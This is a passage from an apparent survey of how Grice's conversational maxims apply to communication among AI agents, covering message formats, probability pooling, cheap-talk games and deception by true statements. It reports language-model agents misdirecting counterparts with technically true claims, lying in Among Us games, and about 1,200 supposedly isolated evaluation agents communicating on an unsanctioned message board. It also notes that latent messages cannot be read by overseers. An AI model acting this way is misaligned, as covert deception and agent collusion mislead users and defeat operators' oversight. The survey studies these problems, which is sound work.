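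Huang and colleagues therefore propose a message with three parts: the action the sender took or wants the next agent to take, the state of affairs that supports the message, and the result. An agent searching for the parcel might report that it checked both studies (action), that both were empty (state), and that the parcel is upstairs (result). The agent can reason at any length in private, but the reasoning stays out of the shared history.

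The state provides the evidence that the second Quality maxim requires, and the action shows the receiver how the message relates to the task. To test whether each part was needed, the researchers removed them one at a time from the messages of two small models that each had part of the evidence. The score measures word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

| Message | Score | Tokens per question |
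|---|---|---|
| Action, state and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| No action | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| No state | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

Cutting the message down to its result made the whole exchange 13% longer. A designer who measures only the length of each message would miss the increase.

In the four-agent sequence, the largest model averaged 73.7% with this format and used 19,083 tokens per problem. A team exchanging unrestricted text averaged 68.0% with 32,762 tokens, and a team of debating agents averaged 73.6% with 99,676 tokens. Debate did better on one set of competition mathematics problems at every model size, but it also ends in a majority vote, so this advantage doesn't prove that the agents needed to read one another's reasoning.

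The researchers then added the format to two coding tools, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and tried them on 500 real software issues. Here the receiver is the same agent at a later step. With the format, OpenHands solved 115 issues instead of 97, and SWE-agent solved 121 instead of 128. If the runs were independent samples, either difference could be chance. The reduction in tokens is much clearer. SWE-agent read 156.0 million tokens instead of 314.6 million, with only 4% fewer calls to the model.

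### True reports that leave out what matters

A message can be true and well supported but still useless. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another that knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent can honestly report only a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. Each would report the same figure whichever type it had seen, so combining the reports doesn't help determine whether they match. If each agent instead names the type it saw, they can tell. The probability reports therefore satisfy Quality but breach the first Quantity maxim.

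Chu and Shen call the missing information the reporting loss:

reporting loss = I(Y; U | S, P)

Y is the answer, U is all the agents' private evidence, S is the information they share, and P is the set of exact probabilities they report. The formula gives how many bits the private evidence would add for a receiver that already had the reports and the shared information. For the connectors, the loss is 1 bit, which is all there was to learn.

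The loss is zero when the agents' observations are independent clues to the same fact. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each have a sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three report a 70% chance of a fault, the receiver can multiply their odds of 7 to 3 to get about 12.7 to 1, or a 93% chance of a fault. Averaging the reports would give only 70%.

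The receiver also has to avoid counting shared evidence more than once. Suppose all three agents have also seen the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and it found a fault. Each now reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying these gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 gives the correct figure, about 38 to 1.

Language models behaved much as the theory predicts. When an order had three requirements, pooling probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases with each of three models, while sending the underlying specifications to a single reader gave the right answer in all 60. In another task, the harm from pooling with the largest model tested was within 0.03 bits of the prediction at all nine settings of the reporting loss.

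Sending facts helps only if the sender can tell which facts matter. In a third task, one agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and the other held the code of the entry they needed. Their messages could use 64 tokens in total. The manual holder could not follow the maxim of Relation until it heard the code, because it did not know which entry was relevant. A fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 right answers out of 100. When the agent with the code spoke first, two models from the Qwen family got all 100 right.

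Writing the manual in hexadecimal, which packs four yes-or-no entries into each character, made it short enough to fit in the message, so the receiver didn't need to ask for entries. The larger Qwen model then answered all 50 sampled cases correctly. With 1,024 entries and a budget of 256 tokens, it still received the complete manual but got 3 of 25 answers wrong. It got all 25 right when the researchers gave it more room to reason, so the message had contained enough information and the model had failed to use it. Wilson and Sperber's point about effort applies here, because a dense message uses fewer words but takes the receiver more work to interpret.

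Asking first also solved all 25 of these cases and delivered 28 tokens, compared with 244 for the full manual. However, it took about 42,600 tokens of processing across all the agents, compared with 5,100 for the full manual. Counting only the words agents exchange can therefore make a method that needs much more processing look more efficient.

Relying on agents to ask also carries the risk that they won't. Gemma, a model from another family, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The smaller Qwen model usually sent the code, and all 18 of its errors in conversations of this kind occurred when the code did not reach the reader. In 17 of them, the reader reported complete certainty although it had not been told which entry to look up.

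### Checking claims before sending them

A designer can build some of Quality into the message format. *MASBench*, a set of teamwork tests by Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*, includes a game in which four to eight agents carry wood, sand and stone to warehouses on a map. Each agent sees only its surroundings and can send one message per round to one teammate. Under the test's message rules, a message has three lines:

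- **State:** The software fills in the sender's position, load, goal and next action.
- **Observation:** The software adds a fact from the evidence available to the sender, such as the space left in a warehouse.
- **Message:** The language model writes one short sentence.

The software rejects invented quantities, false claims about warehouse space, and coordinates that the evidence doesn't support. This directly enforces part of the maxim of Quality, since the model cannot report a place that nobody has seen.

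The table compares free text with this format when agents chose whether to send a message and to whom. The score is a percentage of what a planner with the full map achieved.

| Model | Score, free text | Score, fixed format | Message tokens, free text | Message tokens, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 59.0 | 60.7 | 3,916 | 2,105 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 30.4 | 1,984 | 1,592 |
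| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 2,527 | 1,857 |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.8 | 62.1 | 3,548 | 2,167 |

The scores rose by only one to two points. Chu and colleagues did not test the format without the rejection rule, so we can't tell how much the rule contributed. If the count includes everything the models wrote while deciding whether and what to send, the percentage saved grows for GPT-5-nano but shrinks for the other three models. DeepSeek's total barely changed.

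A fixed format made much more difference in a scheduling task, where five agents with private calendars had to find a 20-minute slot when all were free. Qwen-Plus teams that had notes on earlier proposals but conversed freely succeeded 40% of the time. When agents also had to propose times and vote in a set format, they succeeded 63.5% of the time. Free conversation left room for ambiguity. In one failed attempt, four agents had accepted a time that suited everybody, and the fifth replied with only the time. A person would probably take this as agreement, but the agent counting the votes treated the proposal as still open, and the team ran out of rounds. Voting 1 or 0 removes this ambiguity, as the maxim of Manner recommends.

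Even when a message has been checked against the sender's evidence, the receiver may still misuse it. In one game, a teammate told an agent that a warehouse had room for sand. When the agent arrived, its own view showed no room for sand. It assumed that its display was slow to update, trusted the teammate's "verified report" and tried to unload, but failed. The message would have been more useful if it had included the time of the observation, so that the receiver could compare it with newer evidence.

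### Passing on conclusions without their uncertainty

Trusting a confident teammate does more damage when everyone in the team does it. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four simple searchers, not language models, looking for a target on a grid of 2,500 squares. Each searcher kept a probability for every square, moved towards the most likely one, and could see only the 25 squares around it. The team had 200 steps, enough for one searcher to cover at most 40% of the grid.

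The researchers compared silence with three ways of sharing beliefs. Some searchers announced their most likely square at every step. Others sent their five most likely squares with the probability of each. A third group sent this list only when their overall uncertainty had changed noticeably since their last message. Every message also included a figure for the sender's overall uncertainty. The last two columns show runs in which two searchers had to reach the target.

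| What searchers send | Success, two must arrive | Success, all four must arrive | Messages per run | Failed runs in which searchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4% | 1.6% | 0 | – |
| Likeliest square, every step | 38.8% | 38.5% | 1,856 | 96% |
| Five squares with probabilities, every step | 63.9% | 61.1% | 1,537 | 99% |
| Five squares with probabilities, after a change | 73.4% | 69.8% | 19 | 6% |

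Announcing a single square was slightly worse than silence when only two searchers had to arrive. At the start, every square has a probability of about 0.04%, so the square a searcher calls most likely is little more than a random pick. Announcing it violates the second Quality maxim, which forbids claims made without adequate evidence. If the others follow, they all search the same area and leave the rest of the grid unexplored.

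Including probabilities in the messages helped a lot, although five squares are still far from a full account of what a searcher believes. But almost every failed run ended with the searchers agreeing on a wrong answer, which Farr and colleagues call malignant epistemic herding. This happens because the searchers receive their own earlier guesses back from one another and count them as new evidence, just as uncorrected pooling counted the machine inspection three times. At each step, a searcher adds the probabilities it receives to its own, then rescales the total to 100%. Suppose all four searchers give the same five squares a probability of 1% each. One exchange raises each of these squares to about 1.9%, even if nobody has looked at them, and makes the squares that no message mentioned less likely.

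Sending a message only after a change breaks this loop. It also fits the second Quantity maxim, since the receiver learns nothing new from a repeated belief. But sending fewer messages did not by itself improve success. When three searchers had to arrive, a very low threshold cut the messages from about 1,600 to 51 per run, but success stayed at about 62%. Success reached 70% at the threshold used in the table and 76% at a higher one.

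The drop in herding from 99% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The researchers count a failed run as herding if the searchers' beliefs are similar at the end, and beliefs will naturally differ more when searchers rarely talk. The higher success rate is better evidence that the change helped.

For a team of language models, these results suggest attaching the evidence to each conclusion and naming its original source. If three teammates make the same claim, the receiver can then check whether they made three separate observations or are all repeating one. Without that information, their agreement is poor evidence that the claim is true.

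### What protocols guarantee about form and meaning

Agents built by different companies need common rules before they can exchange these messages. Two prominent examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents on different platforms describe their abilities and send one another messages. *Beyond Message Passing* surveys 18 such protocols and separates three jobs: delivering a message, giving it a structure that both sides can process, and ensuring that both sides understand it the same way. Most of the protocols do the first two well but offer limited support for the third.

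In the survey's example, an agent receives a request to book a flight to Springfield. A protocol can guarantee that the request arrives intact and has a destination in the right field, but it doesn't determine whether the sender meant Springfield, Illinois, or Springfield, Massachusetts. The protocol therefore meets the requirement in Grice's maxim of Manner to be orderly, but not the requirement to avoid ambiguity. A designer could require an airport code instead of a city name, but such fixes work only for ambiguities the designer has foreseen. For the rest, developers have to write their own instructions telling agents when to ask for clarification and what to confirm. If those instructions differ, two agents may follow the same protocol and still misunderstand each other.

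Older languages for software agents, such as KQML, tried to standardise meaning as well. They marked each message as a query, a commitment or a statement of belief, and relied on hand-built dictionaries of concepts. According to the survey, these dictionaries took a lot of work to maintain and were too rigid for open-ended tasks. Language models avoid this rigidity because they can interpret ordinary words, but using ordinary words brings back ambiguity.

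The maxims can also help a designer judge a protocol between ordinary programs. *Conversational Concurrency* (Garnock-Jones, 2017) treats software components that run at the same time as partners in a conversation, sharing knowledge to reach a common goal. Garnock-Jones uses the maxims as design advice and as a test for each communication, and notes that they can clash and that a component can violate them by accident.

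A thermometer that reports to other components illustrates such a clash. If it sends a reading every second, most of its messages repeat what the others already have. If it reports only changes, a component that starts up later won't have the current temperature. Garnock-Jones proposes a shared "dataspace" where components post facts and withdraw them. A component that starts late can find the current temperature there, and the thermometer can remove a reading that is no longer true. Language-model teams usually can't withdraw messages from their history, so an old claim about warehouse space stays in view after the warehouse has filled up.

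### Messages that people cannot read

In every format so far, agents exchange text or symbols with a known meaning. In latent communication, one model instead passes its internal numerical states directly to another.

Exchanging embeddings preserves information that text discards. A language model produces text by calculating a probability for every token in its vocabulary, choosing one, and repeating the process. If it gives 60% to "Illinois" and 40% to "Massachusetts" and chooses the first, the reader sees only "Illinois" and not the model's uncertainty. The same loss occurs when a searcher announces only its most likely square. *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (Pham and colleagues, 2024), which Chu and Shen cite as an example of exchanging embeddings instead of text, describes a method that doesn't require choosing a token. The sender transmits an average of the embeddings, or numerical codes,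 for all the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Latent communication can also save computation. A sender that passes on its internal states does not have to write out its reasoning one token at a time, and the receiver may not have to process that reasoning from the beginning. But this can use more bandwidth. One token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a single internal state of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, much of which may be useless to the receiver. The two models also need compatible internal states, so the method is easiest between copies of the same model and harder between agents from different companies.

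Grice's maxim of manner is hard to apply to latent messages because its demand for clarity assumes a hearer, and a latent message has two audiences. It may be clear to the receiving model but unreadable to the people responsible for the system. A manual written in hexadecimal is also hard to read at a glance, but anyone who knows the rule can decode it, whereas nobody has a comparable rule for a model's internal states.

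When messages are less readable, the other maxims also become harder to check. The rule in *MASBench* can reject a false coordinate because the software can find it in the text and compare it with the evidence. Chu and Shen could trace wrong answers to a missing code because they could see which facts had reached the reader. With latent messages, an engineer might see only that the team had failed.

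One compromise is to have the sender write a text summary for people alongside each latent message. This loses some of the efficiency of latent messages, and the summary may not match what the receiver actually uses. An engineer could test for a mismatch by giving the receiver the summary in place of the latent message and checking whether it acts the same way. If it acts differently, the latent message contained something the summary left out or got wrong.

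## What happens to the maxims when interests differ?

When a sender and a receiver want different things, the sender usually becomes vague, breaking the first Quantity maxim before it breaks Quality. If their interests differ enough, the messages convey nothing. Grice's maxims describe how to serve a purpose that everyone in the conversation accepts, but many artificial agents share only part of a purpose. For example, one company's purchasing agent and another's sales agent both want a deal, but at different prices.

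Asher and Lascarides linked Gricean cooperation to aligned preferences, and Grim's senders became truthful without a shared reward because the agents around them had similar habits. Neither result establishes how much a sender will reveal when its interests only partly overlap with the receiver's.

### Why a small conflict makes a sender vague

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, answered this question with a model that economists still use. Suppose one agent, the sender, knows what fraction m of a shared computer a job needs, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It sends a message to a second agent, the receiver, which then reserves a fraction y. The receiver loses (y − m)², so it wants to reserve exactly what the job needs. The sender loses (y − m − b)², so it wants the receiver to reserve b more than the job needs.

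The messages are cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) explains that such messages are free to send, don't commit the sender to anything, and have no built-in link to what the sender does, so the sender can lie.

Exact reports cannot last under these conditions. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would add b to the true value. The receiver would learn to subtract b, and the sender would then add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that in any stable outcome the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

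Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, works out the intervals for this case:

1. A receiver that learns only the interval reserves its midpoint, which is the average need.
2. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, senders just to one side of the boundary would switch.
3. A sender at boundary a wants a + b, so a + b must lie halfway between the two midpoints. This happens only if the upper interval is 4b longer than the lower one.
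4. If the first interval has length ℓ, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ is positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1.

With b = 1/20, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the sender can convey at most three. The boundaries fall near 0.13 and 0.47, and the receiver reserves 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, depending on the interval. With b = 1/4, the sender cannot convey even two intervals. The table uses the largest possible number of intervals for each bias.

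| Sender's bias b | Intervals | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact value | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

The intervals are narrowest at the low end, where the message goes against the sender's wish for more. Jiang also describes a version in which stock analysts, who may or may not be biased, can credibly convey bad news but not good news.

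The sender loses from its own vagueness too. Its average loss is always b² more than the receiver's, so with b = 1/20 it loses 0.018 when it conveys three intervals and 0.086 when it conveys nothing. It would prefer to commit in advance to reporting exactly, but nothing can hold it to that commitment once it knows the value. The agents can also end up worse off than the table shows. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) notes that an outcome with uninformative messages always exists, whatever the players' interests.

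In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, human senders conveyed less as interests diverged, but they consistently revealed somewhat more than the theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) proposes the same theoretical model as a benchmark for strategic vagueness in language models' advice. Its rationale is that a language model usually gives advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit beforehand to a way of reporting them.

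### Does the vague sender still tell the truth?

A sender that says "between 0.13 and 0.47" can be truthful, but it breaches the first Quantity maxim because it knows the exact number and the receiver needs it. The model doesn't require the sender to be truthful, either. Every sender whose number falls in the middle interval could say "0.6" instead, as long as the receiver had learned to reserve 0.30 on hearing it. The two agents would do just as well, but a newcomer who took "0.6" literally would reserve twice as much.

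Chatain asks when truthful signalling can be stable if senders are allowed to say anything. Many earlier game-theoretic accounts of Grice let senders choose only among true messages, which builds Quality into the game. Chatain instead gives each signal a fixed literal meaning and calls a sender Gricean if its signal is certainly true, given what it knows, and no other available signal that is certainly true has a strictly stronger meaning.

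The three-interval code passes this test if each signal literally means its interval, because every message is then true and the sender has no stronger true message available. The sender breaches Quantity only if the language also has words for exact values, as English does. Chatain also points out that any behaviour counts as Gricean under some assignment of meanings, since a designer could define every signal as a statement that is always true. Designers can therefore use the maxims to detect strategic vagueness only if someone fixes the vocabulary and its meanings independently of how the agents behave.

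Even under this definition, truthfulness can break down without any conflict of interest, as it did in the cookie game.

### Can competing agents learn to communicate?

Crawford and Sobel's theorem describes which outcomes are stable, but learning agents might never reach them. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of up to five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries. Each agent valued each item at 0 to 10 points and could not see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a split, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they reached a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns without agreeing, both got nothing.

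The researchers varied what the agents could send. On one channel, an agent's proposal was visible to its partner and binding. On the other, the agents exchanged strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, and their proposals were hidden. Self-interested agents each earned only their own points, while "prosocial" agents each earned the pair's total. The table gives the pair's total as a share of the highest possible.

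| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 77% | 75% | 87% |
| Prosocial | 95% | 99% | 92% |

Symbols helped only the prosocial agents. Self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the second agent's private values from the messages. It was right 81% of the time for prosocial pairs and 25% for self-interested pairs, compared with 20% without any messages. The researchers concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge, but suspected that self-interested agents might do better in repeated games, where an agent could punish a partner whose messages and proposals did not match.

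Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Emergent Communication under Competition*. They built a game with an adjustable amount of conflict. The sender sees its target, a point on a circle, and sends one symbol. The receiver, whose target lies a fixed angle away from the sender's, then chooses a point. Each agent's loss is the distance between the chosen point and its own target. At 0° the targets coincide, and at 180° one agent's gain is always the other's loss. Without communication, the chosen point is on average 90° from each target.

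Self-interested agents learned to communicate without special training rewards, and their combined error rose steadily with the angle between their targets. At 120° the messages carried almost no useful information, which fits Crawford and Sobel's finding that communication breaks down once interests diverge enough. These are the best results from 100 training configurations at each angle, so they show what such agents can learn rather than what they usually learn.

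The researchers also found that passing information to a receiver can leave the sender worse off. When the agents' targets were 120° or 150° apart and senders could transmit any number instead of a symbol from a fixed list, receivers found their own targets almost exactly. The senders' errors were then close to 120° and 150°, worse than the 90° they would have had without a signal. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this manipulation, and reserve "communication" for cases in which both agents gain. The sum of the two errors can't distinguish these cases, since at 120° apart, errors of 0° and 120° have the same total as errors of 60° each. The researchers therefore compared squared errors, which favour the even split.

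They then returned to the negotiation game but, despite help from the original team, could not reproduce the result for symbols. Cao and colleagues had found unstable but roughly even splits. In the new runs, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, just as it did with no channel. To find out why, the researchers let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. The second agent revealed its proposals, while the first learned to hide everything because it was already winning without communicating.

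Finally, they changed the ending of the game so that the agents reached a deal only when one repeated the other's latest proposal, which made silence equally bad for both. Self-interested agents then used the symbols, and both earned more than they did without them. The agents still played each game only once, so communication does not require repeated play. It does not require a shared reward either, provided that each agent stands to gain from being understood.

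### Deceiving with true statements

Vagueness leaves a receiver less certain, but a sender can also lead it to a false conclusion without saying anything false. Grice remarked that a speaker may quietly violate a maxim. In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack developed this remark into information manipulation theory, which holds that people deceive by covertly breaching any of the four groups of maxims. Because the theory depends on the receiver not noticing the breach, it can describe messages between machines whether or not a machine can lie.

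Suppose that the parcel from the earlier example is in the front bedroom, and the sender does not want the receiver to find it. Each answer below breaches a different maxim:

| Maxim | Answer | True? | What the receiver is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "In one of the front rooms" | Yes | The sender doesn't know which one |
| Quality | "In the front study" | No | It is in the front study |
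| Relation | "The courier usually leaves parcels in a study" | Yes, if that is the courier's habit | It is in a study |
| Manner | "In the bedroom", to a receiver that has seen only the back one | Yes | It is in the back bedroom |

McCornack asked people what they would say in situations that tempt people to lie, without telling them to lie or be truthful. Most answers mixed true and false elements. In later experiments, people rated breaches of all four maxims as deceptive, and breaches of Quality as the most deceptive. Participants in Hong Kong, however, considered only breaches of Quality and Relation deceptive. Critics objected that McCornack's theory lists breaches without explaining how a false implicature arises, and McCornack later called it a useful framework but not really a theory.

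The Rational Speech Act model supplies part of the missing explanation. In the example with the coloured shapes, a sender that wants the receiver to overlook the blue circle can truthfully say "blue", because a pragmatic receiver will then favour the blue square. The reasoning that helps a receiver interpret a cooperative sender also makes it easier for an uncooperative sender to mislead the receiver.

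Language-model agents seem to favour deceiving without making a specific false claim. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting for a user had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting the task they wanted. Of 100 agents, 66 misdirected the other side in this way, and 28 did not deceive. One common excuse was a real appointment that the agent presented as fixed, although agents with no motive to deceive treated it as movable. A rule that only checks whether statements are false would miss much of this deception.

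Evasion may also be safer for the sender. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied language models playing *Among Us*. False statements and silence tended to be associated with losing, while vague statements showed no clear link to the result. These are correlations, and agents may lie more when already under suspicion.

Researchers have begun to audit models for more than false statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication from omission and from "pragmatic distortion", in which a technically true statement misleads through framing, selective emphasis or implicature. *DECOR* (2026) uses information manipulation theory to audit deception by language models.

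### What a receiver can do

A receiver that can check claims gains more than protection from lies. If the sender in the computer example always wants as much capacity as it can get, it can convey nothing through cheap talk. Now suppose that it can prove what the job needs or stay silent, but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this kind of model to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981.

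If every sender stayed silent, the receiver would reserve 0.5. Any sender whose job needed more would prove it. Silence would then mean a need below 0.5, so the receiver would reserve only 0.25, and senders with needs between 0.25 and 0.5 would prove theirs too. The process continues until a silent sender gets nothing and almost every sender reveals its exact need. Enforcing Quality therefore enforces Quantity as well. The argument fails if the sender might have no evidence, because silence could then result from that lack of evidence rather than a low need.

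Reputation can take the place of proof when agents meet repeatedly. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, describe a model by Olszewski in which some senders always tell the truth and the others want to pass for them. If they want this strongly enough and the receiver has some information of its own, the only stable outcome is full disclosure. But recognising partners also helps agents that exploit others. Cao and colleagues trained a self-interested agent with a community of ten, only one of which was prosocial. When the self-interested agent moved first and could see proposals, name tags raised its reward against the prosocial partner from 81% to 96% of the most it could get.

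Costly signals discourage exaggeration by penalizing it. In the computer example, a designer could charge the sender 2b for each unit of capacity its message leads the receiver to reserve. The sender's loss becomes (y − m − b)² + 2by, which is lowest at y = m. This is also the best outcome for the receiver, so the sender can report the true number. With b = 1/20, the charge averages 0.05, which is more than the greater accuracy is worth to the sender, so a sender with a choice would refuse the scheme unless the designer returned the money as a fixed payment. The designer must also know b, which may be hard to learn.

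Telling the receiver about the sender's incentives is easier but less reliable. Chung and Harbaugh found in experiments with people that this disclosure can improve communication but doesn't ensure unbiased advice.

An unreliable channel can also help when interests differ. Blume and colleagues retell an example from Roger Myerson in which the sender uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in just one of two states. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the bird got lost or was never sent, and that doubt protects the sender enough that it is willing to send the message. With a reliable channel, the sender would have conveyed nothing. The usual advice to keep channels clear suits agents with a shared goal, for whom noise only destroys information, but designers should check whether interests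 conflict before applying it.

### Honesty depends on the role

Agents with opposed interests may still accept rules about what each owes the other. *Honesty and Its Limits* argues that honest speech means following the whole cooperative principle, not only the maxim of Quality. In one example, Saint Athanasius is rowing on a river when his persecutors row towards him and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows past. His answer is true, but it tells them less than the exchange requires. On this view, it is dishonest, though less so than a lie.

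This verdict is questionable because Grice's principle requires what the *accepted* purpose of an exchange calls for, and Athanasius never accepted the purpose of helping his persecutors find him. The example works only if answering a question amounts to accepting its purpose.

The paper's cases about social roles are more useful for agents that negotiate. A lawyer's role in court includes withholding facts that would harm her client, as long as she doesn't mislead the court. Poker players may bluff because the game allows it. By the same reasoning, a purchasing agent need not reveal the highest price its owner would pay. But lying about whether its owner had the money would undermine the deal both sides are trying to reach.

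*Honesty and Its Limits* also proposes a fifth maxim, Consideration. A speaker should not assert something if it has reason to believe that the listener, given the listener's stakes, would not rely on the speaker's evidence. For example, someone who has read a forecast of dry weather can tell a friend deciding whether to take an umbrella that it won't rain, but she should hedge if the friend is planning a hike that rain would make dangerous. The designer has to give the sender a reason to be this careful when its payoff differs from the receiver's. When they share a payoff, the sender already has a reason, because a mistake lowers the payoff for both.

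The paper sets three limits on honesty as a goal for AI. The goal applies only to systems that people can aptly treat as persons, since a tool can be reliable but not trustworthy in the full sense. Honesty also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding may be the right thing to do. Finally, what honesty requires is unclear when a system's role is unsettled. People use the same chatbot as a friend, a lawyer and a therapist, and each role calls for a different amount of disclosure. An agent that advises one party and negotiates with another faces the same difficulty, although a designer can reduce it by stating the role at the start of each exchange.

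### Whose purpose counts?

The paper borrows a case in which a boss asks an accountant to lie to the auditors. Lying would keep a promise to the boss, so it would be honest towards the boss but dishonest towards the auditors. Artificial agents can be in the same position, because they often work for people other than the agents they exchange messages with. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

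Messages on such a board could be true, relevant, brief and clear, and so satisfy every maxim when judged by the agents' own purpose. Measuring the value of a signal would not reveal the problem either, because that value is calculated only from the receiver's payoff. Someone has to examine the agents' purpose as well as their messages to find out whether their cooperation serves their operators.

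## Do the maxims apply to agents without intentions or fixed meanings?

Most of what the maxims require of a signal makes sense even for an agent with no intentions. Flouting and implicature are exceptions, because they need a sender that expects the receiver to recognize what it is doing. For a signal to be true, it needs a meaning that doesn't shift whenever two agents change their habits. Sincerity can also be hard to check in practice, since an outsider may be unable to find out what an agent believes.

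### What a speaker has to intend

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished natural from non-natural meaning. Spots on the skin mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. In the non-natural sense, three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full, and they still mean this even if the conductor is mistaken and the bus has room.

Grice built up his account of non-natural meaning in three steps:

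1. The speaker must intend to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief. This is not enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to form a belief, but has not told him anything.
2. The speaker must also intend the audience to recognise that intention. This is still not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist and openly intends her to believe that John is dead, but the head would convince her whatever he intended.
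3. The audience's recognition must help to produce the effect. A photograph of a man behaving too familiarly with someone's wife would make the husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him, and not as a doodle. Only the drawing means something in Grice's sense.

A sender trained with the urns described earlier meets none of these conditions. It draws a ball from an urn in which past successes have made some balls more common than others. Grice rejected a theory that would have suited such a sender, in which a sign gets its meaning from conditioning. He pointed out that putting on a tail coat doesn't *mean* that someone is going to a dance, even though people tend to put one on when they are about to go to a dance and anyone who sees them do it will tend to conclude that they are going.

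Planners come closer to meeting the conditions. DialogBot, the card-searching program, chose phrases for their effect on its partner's beliefs, which resembles the first condition. But it assumed that its partner treated a message as just another observation, so it could not have been relying on its partner to recognise why it sent the message.

A sender that uses the Rational Speech Act model can plan for a receiver that considers why the sender chose a word. In the example with the coloured shapes, this receiver gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 when it receives "blue", compared with 0.5 for a literal receiver. A sender that chooses "blue" because of the extra 0.1 relies on the receiver to work out its purpose, which is close to Grice's third condition. Philosophers can still dispute whether the sender's calculation amounts to an intention.

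### Which parts of the theory need intentions

The table applies Grice's ideas to a sender trained only on reward, with no model of its receiver.

| Idea | What it requires | Can the sender meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Being informative | Signals that vary with what the sender has observed | Yes |
| Being relevant | Signals that improve the receiver's choices | Yes |
| Being brief | Signals no longer than the receiver needs | Yes |
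| Saying what is true | A meaning to compare with the facts | Only if something fixes the meaning |
| Not saying what it believes is false | A belief that can differ from the signal | Doubtful |
| Flouting a maxim | A breach that the sender means the receiver to notice | No |
| Implicating something | An expectation that the receiver will work it out | No |

Grim drew a similar line when he called the use of the maxims in implicature "a further matter".

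A receiver can still make a useful inference when the sender implicates nothing. Suppose a sender has learned from reward to say "circle" whenever the target is the blue circle. A receiver that has observed this pattern can conclude from "blue" that the target is the blue square. It relies on a regularity, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease from spots.

This difference affects how a receiver should interpret an odd message. The reader of the teacher's reference letter could ask what the teacher meant by leaving information out. A reward-trained sender doesn't mean anything by an odd message, so the receiver should suspect noise or a gap in the training.

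Skyrms holds that all meaning is natural meaning, and he rejects the idea that signals without intentions are second-rate. In his view, the real difference Grice noticed is between conventional and non-conventional meaning, and natural processes such as evolution and learning create the conventions. His models can describe agents with minds. The state a sender observes could be what it wants to communicate, and the receiver's act could be to conclude that the sender wanted to communicate it. The same models also cover bacteria, which signal without any plausible mental life.

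This reply works for Quantity and Relation, which a researcher can measure from signals, states and payoffs. The urn learner still can't flout a maxim, because no change in the signal's statistics would give it an expectation about what its receiver will notice.

### Deception without an intention to deceive

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes probabilities. In his 2010 book, he extended this approach to deception. A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if it is sent systematically and, as a result, the sender benefits and the receiver is worse off than if the receiver had known the true state. Fallis and Lewis quote and criticise this definition in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

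In the standard example, a female firefly of the genus *Photuris* imitates the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eats the *Photinus* males that approach. We don't have to assume that she has beliefs about what the males believe.

Fallis and Lewis agree that deception requires only a misleading signal that benefits its sender, but they argue that Skyrms's definition covers too much. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups. A player lifts the third cup and finds nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so the probability of a false state has gone up. Yet the player has learned something and has not been misled.

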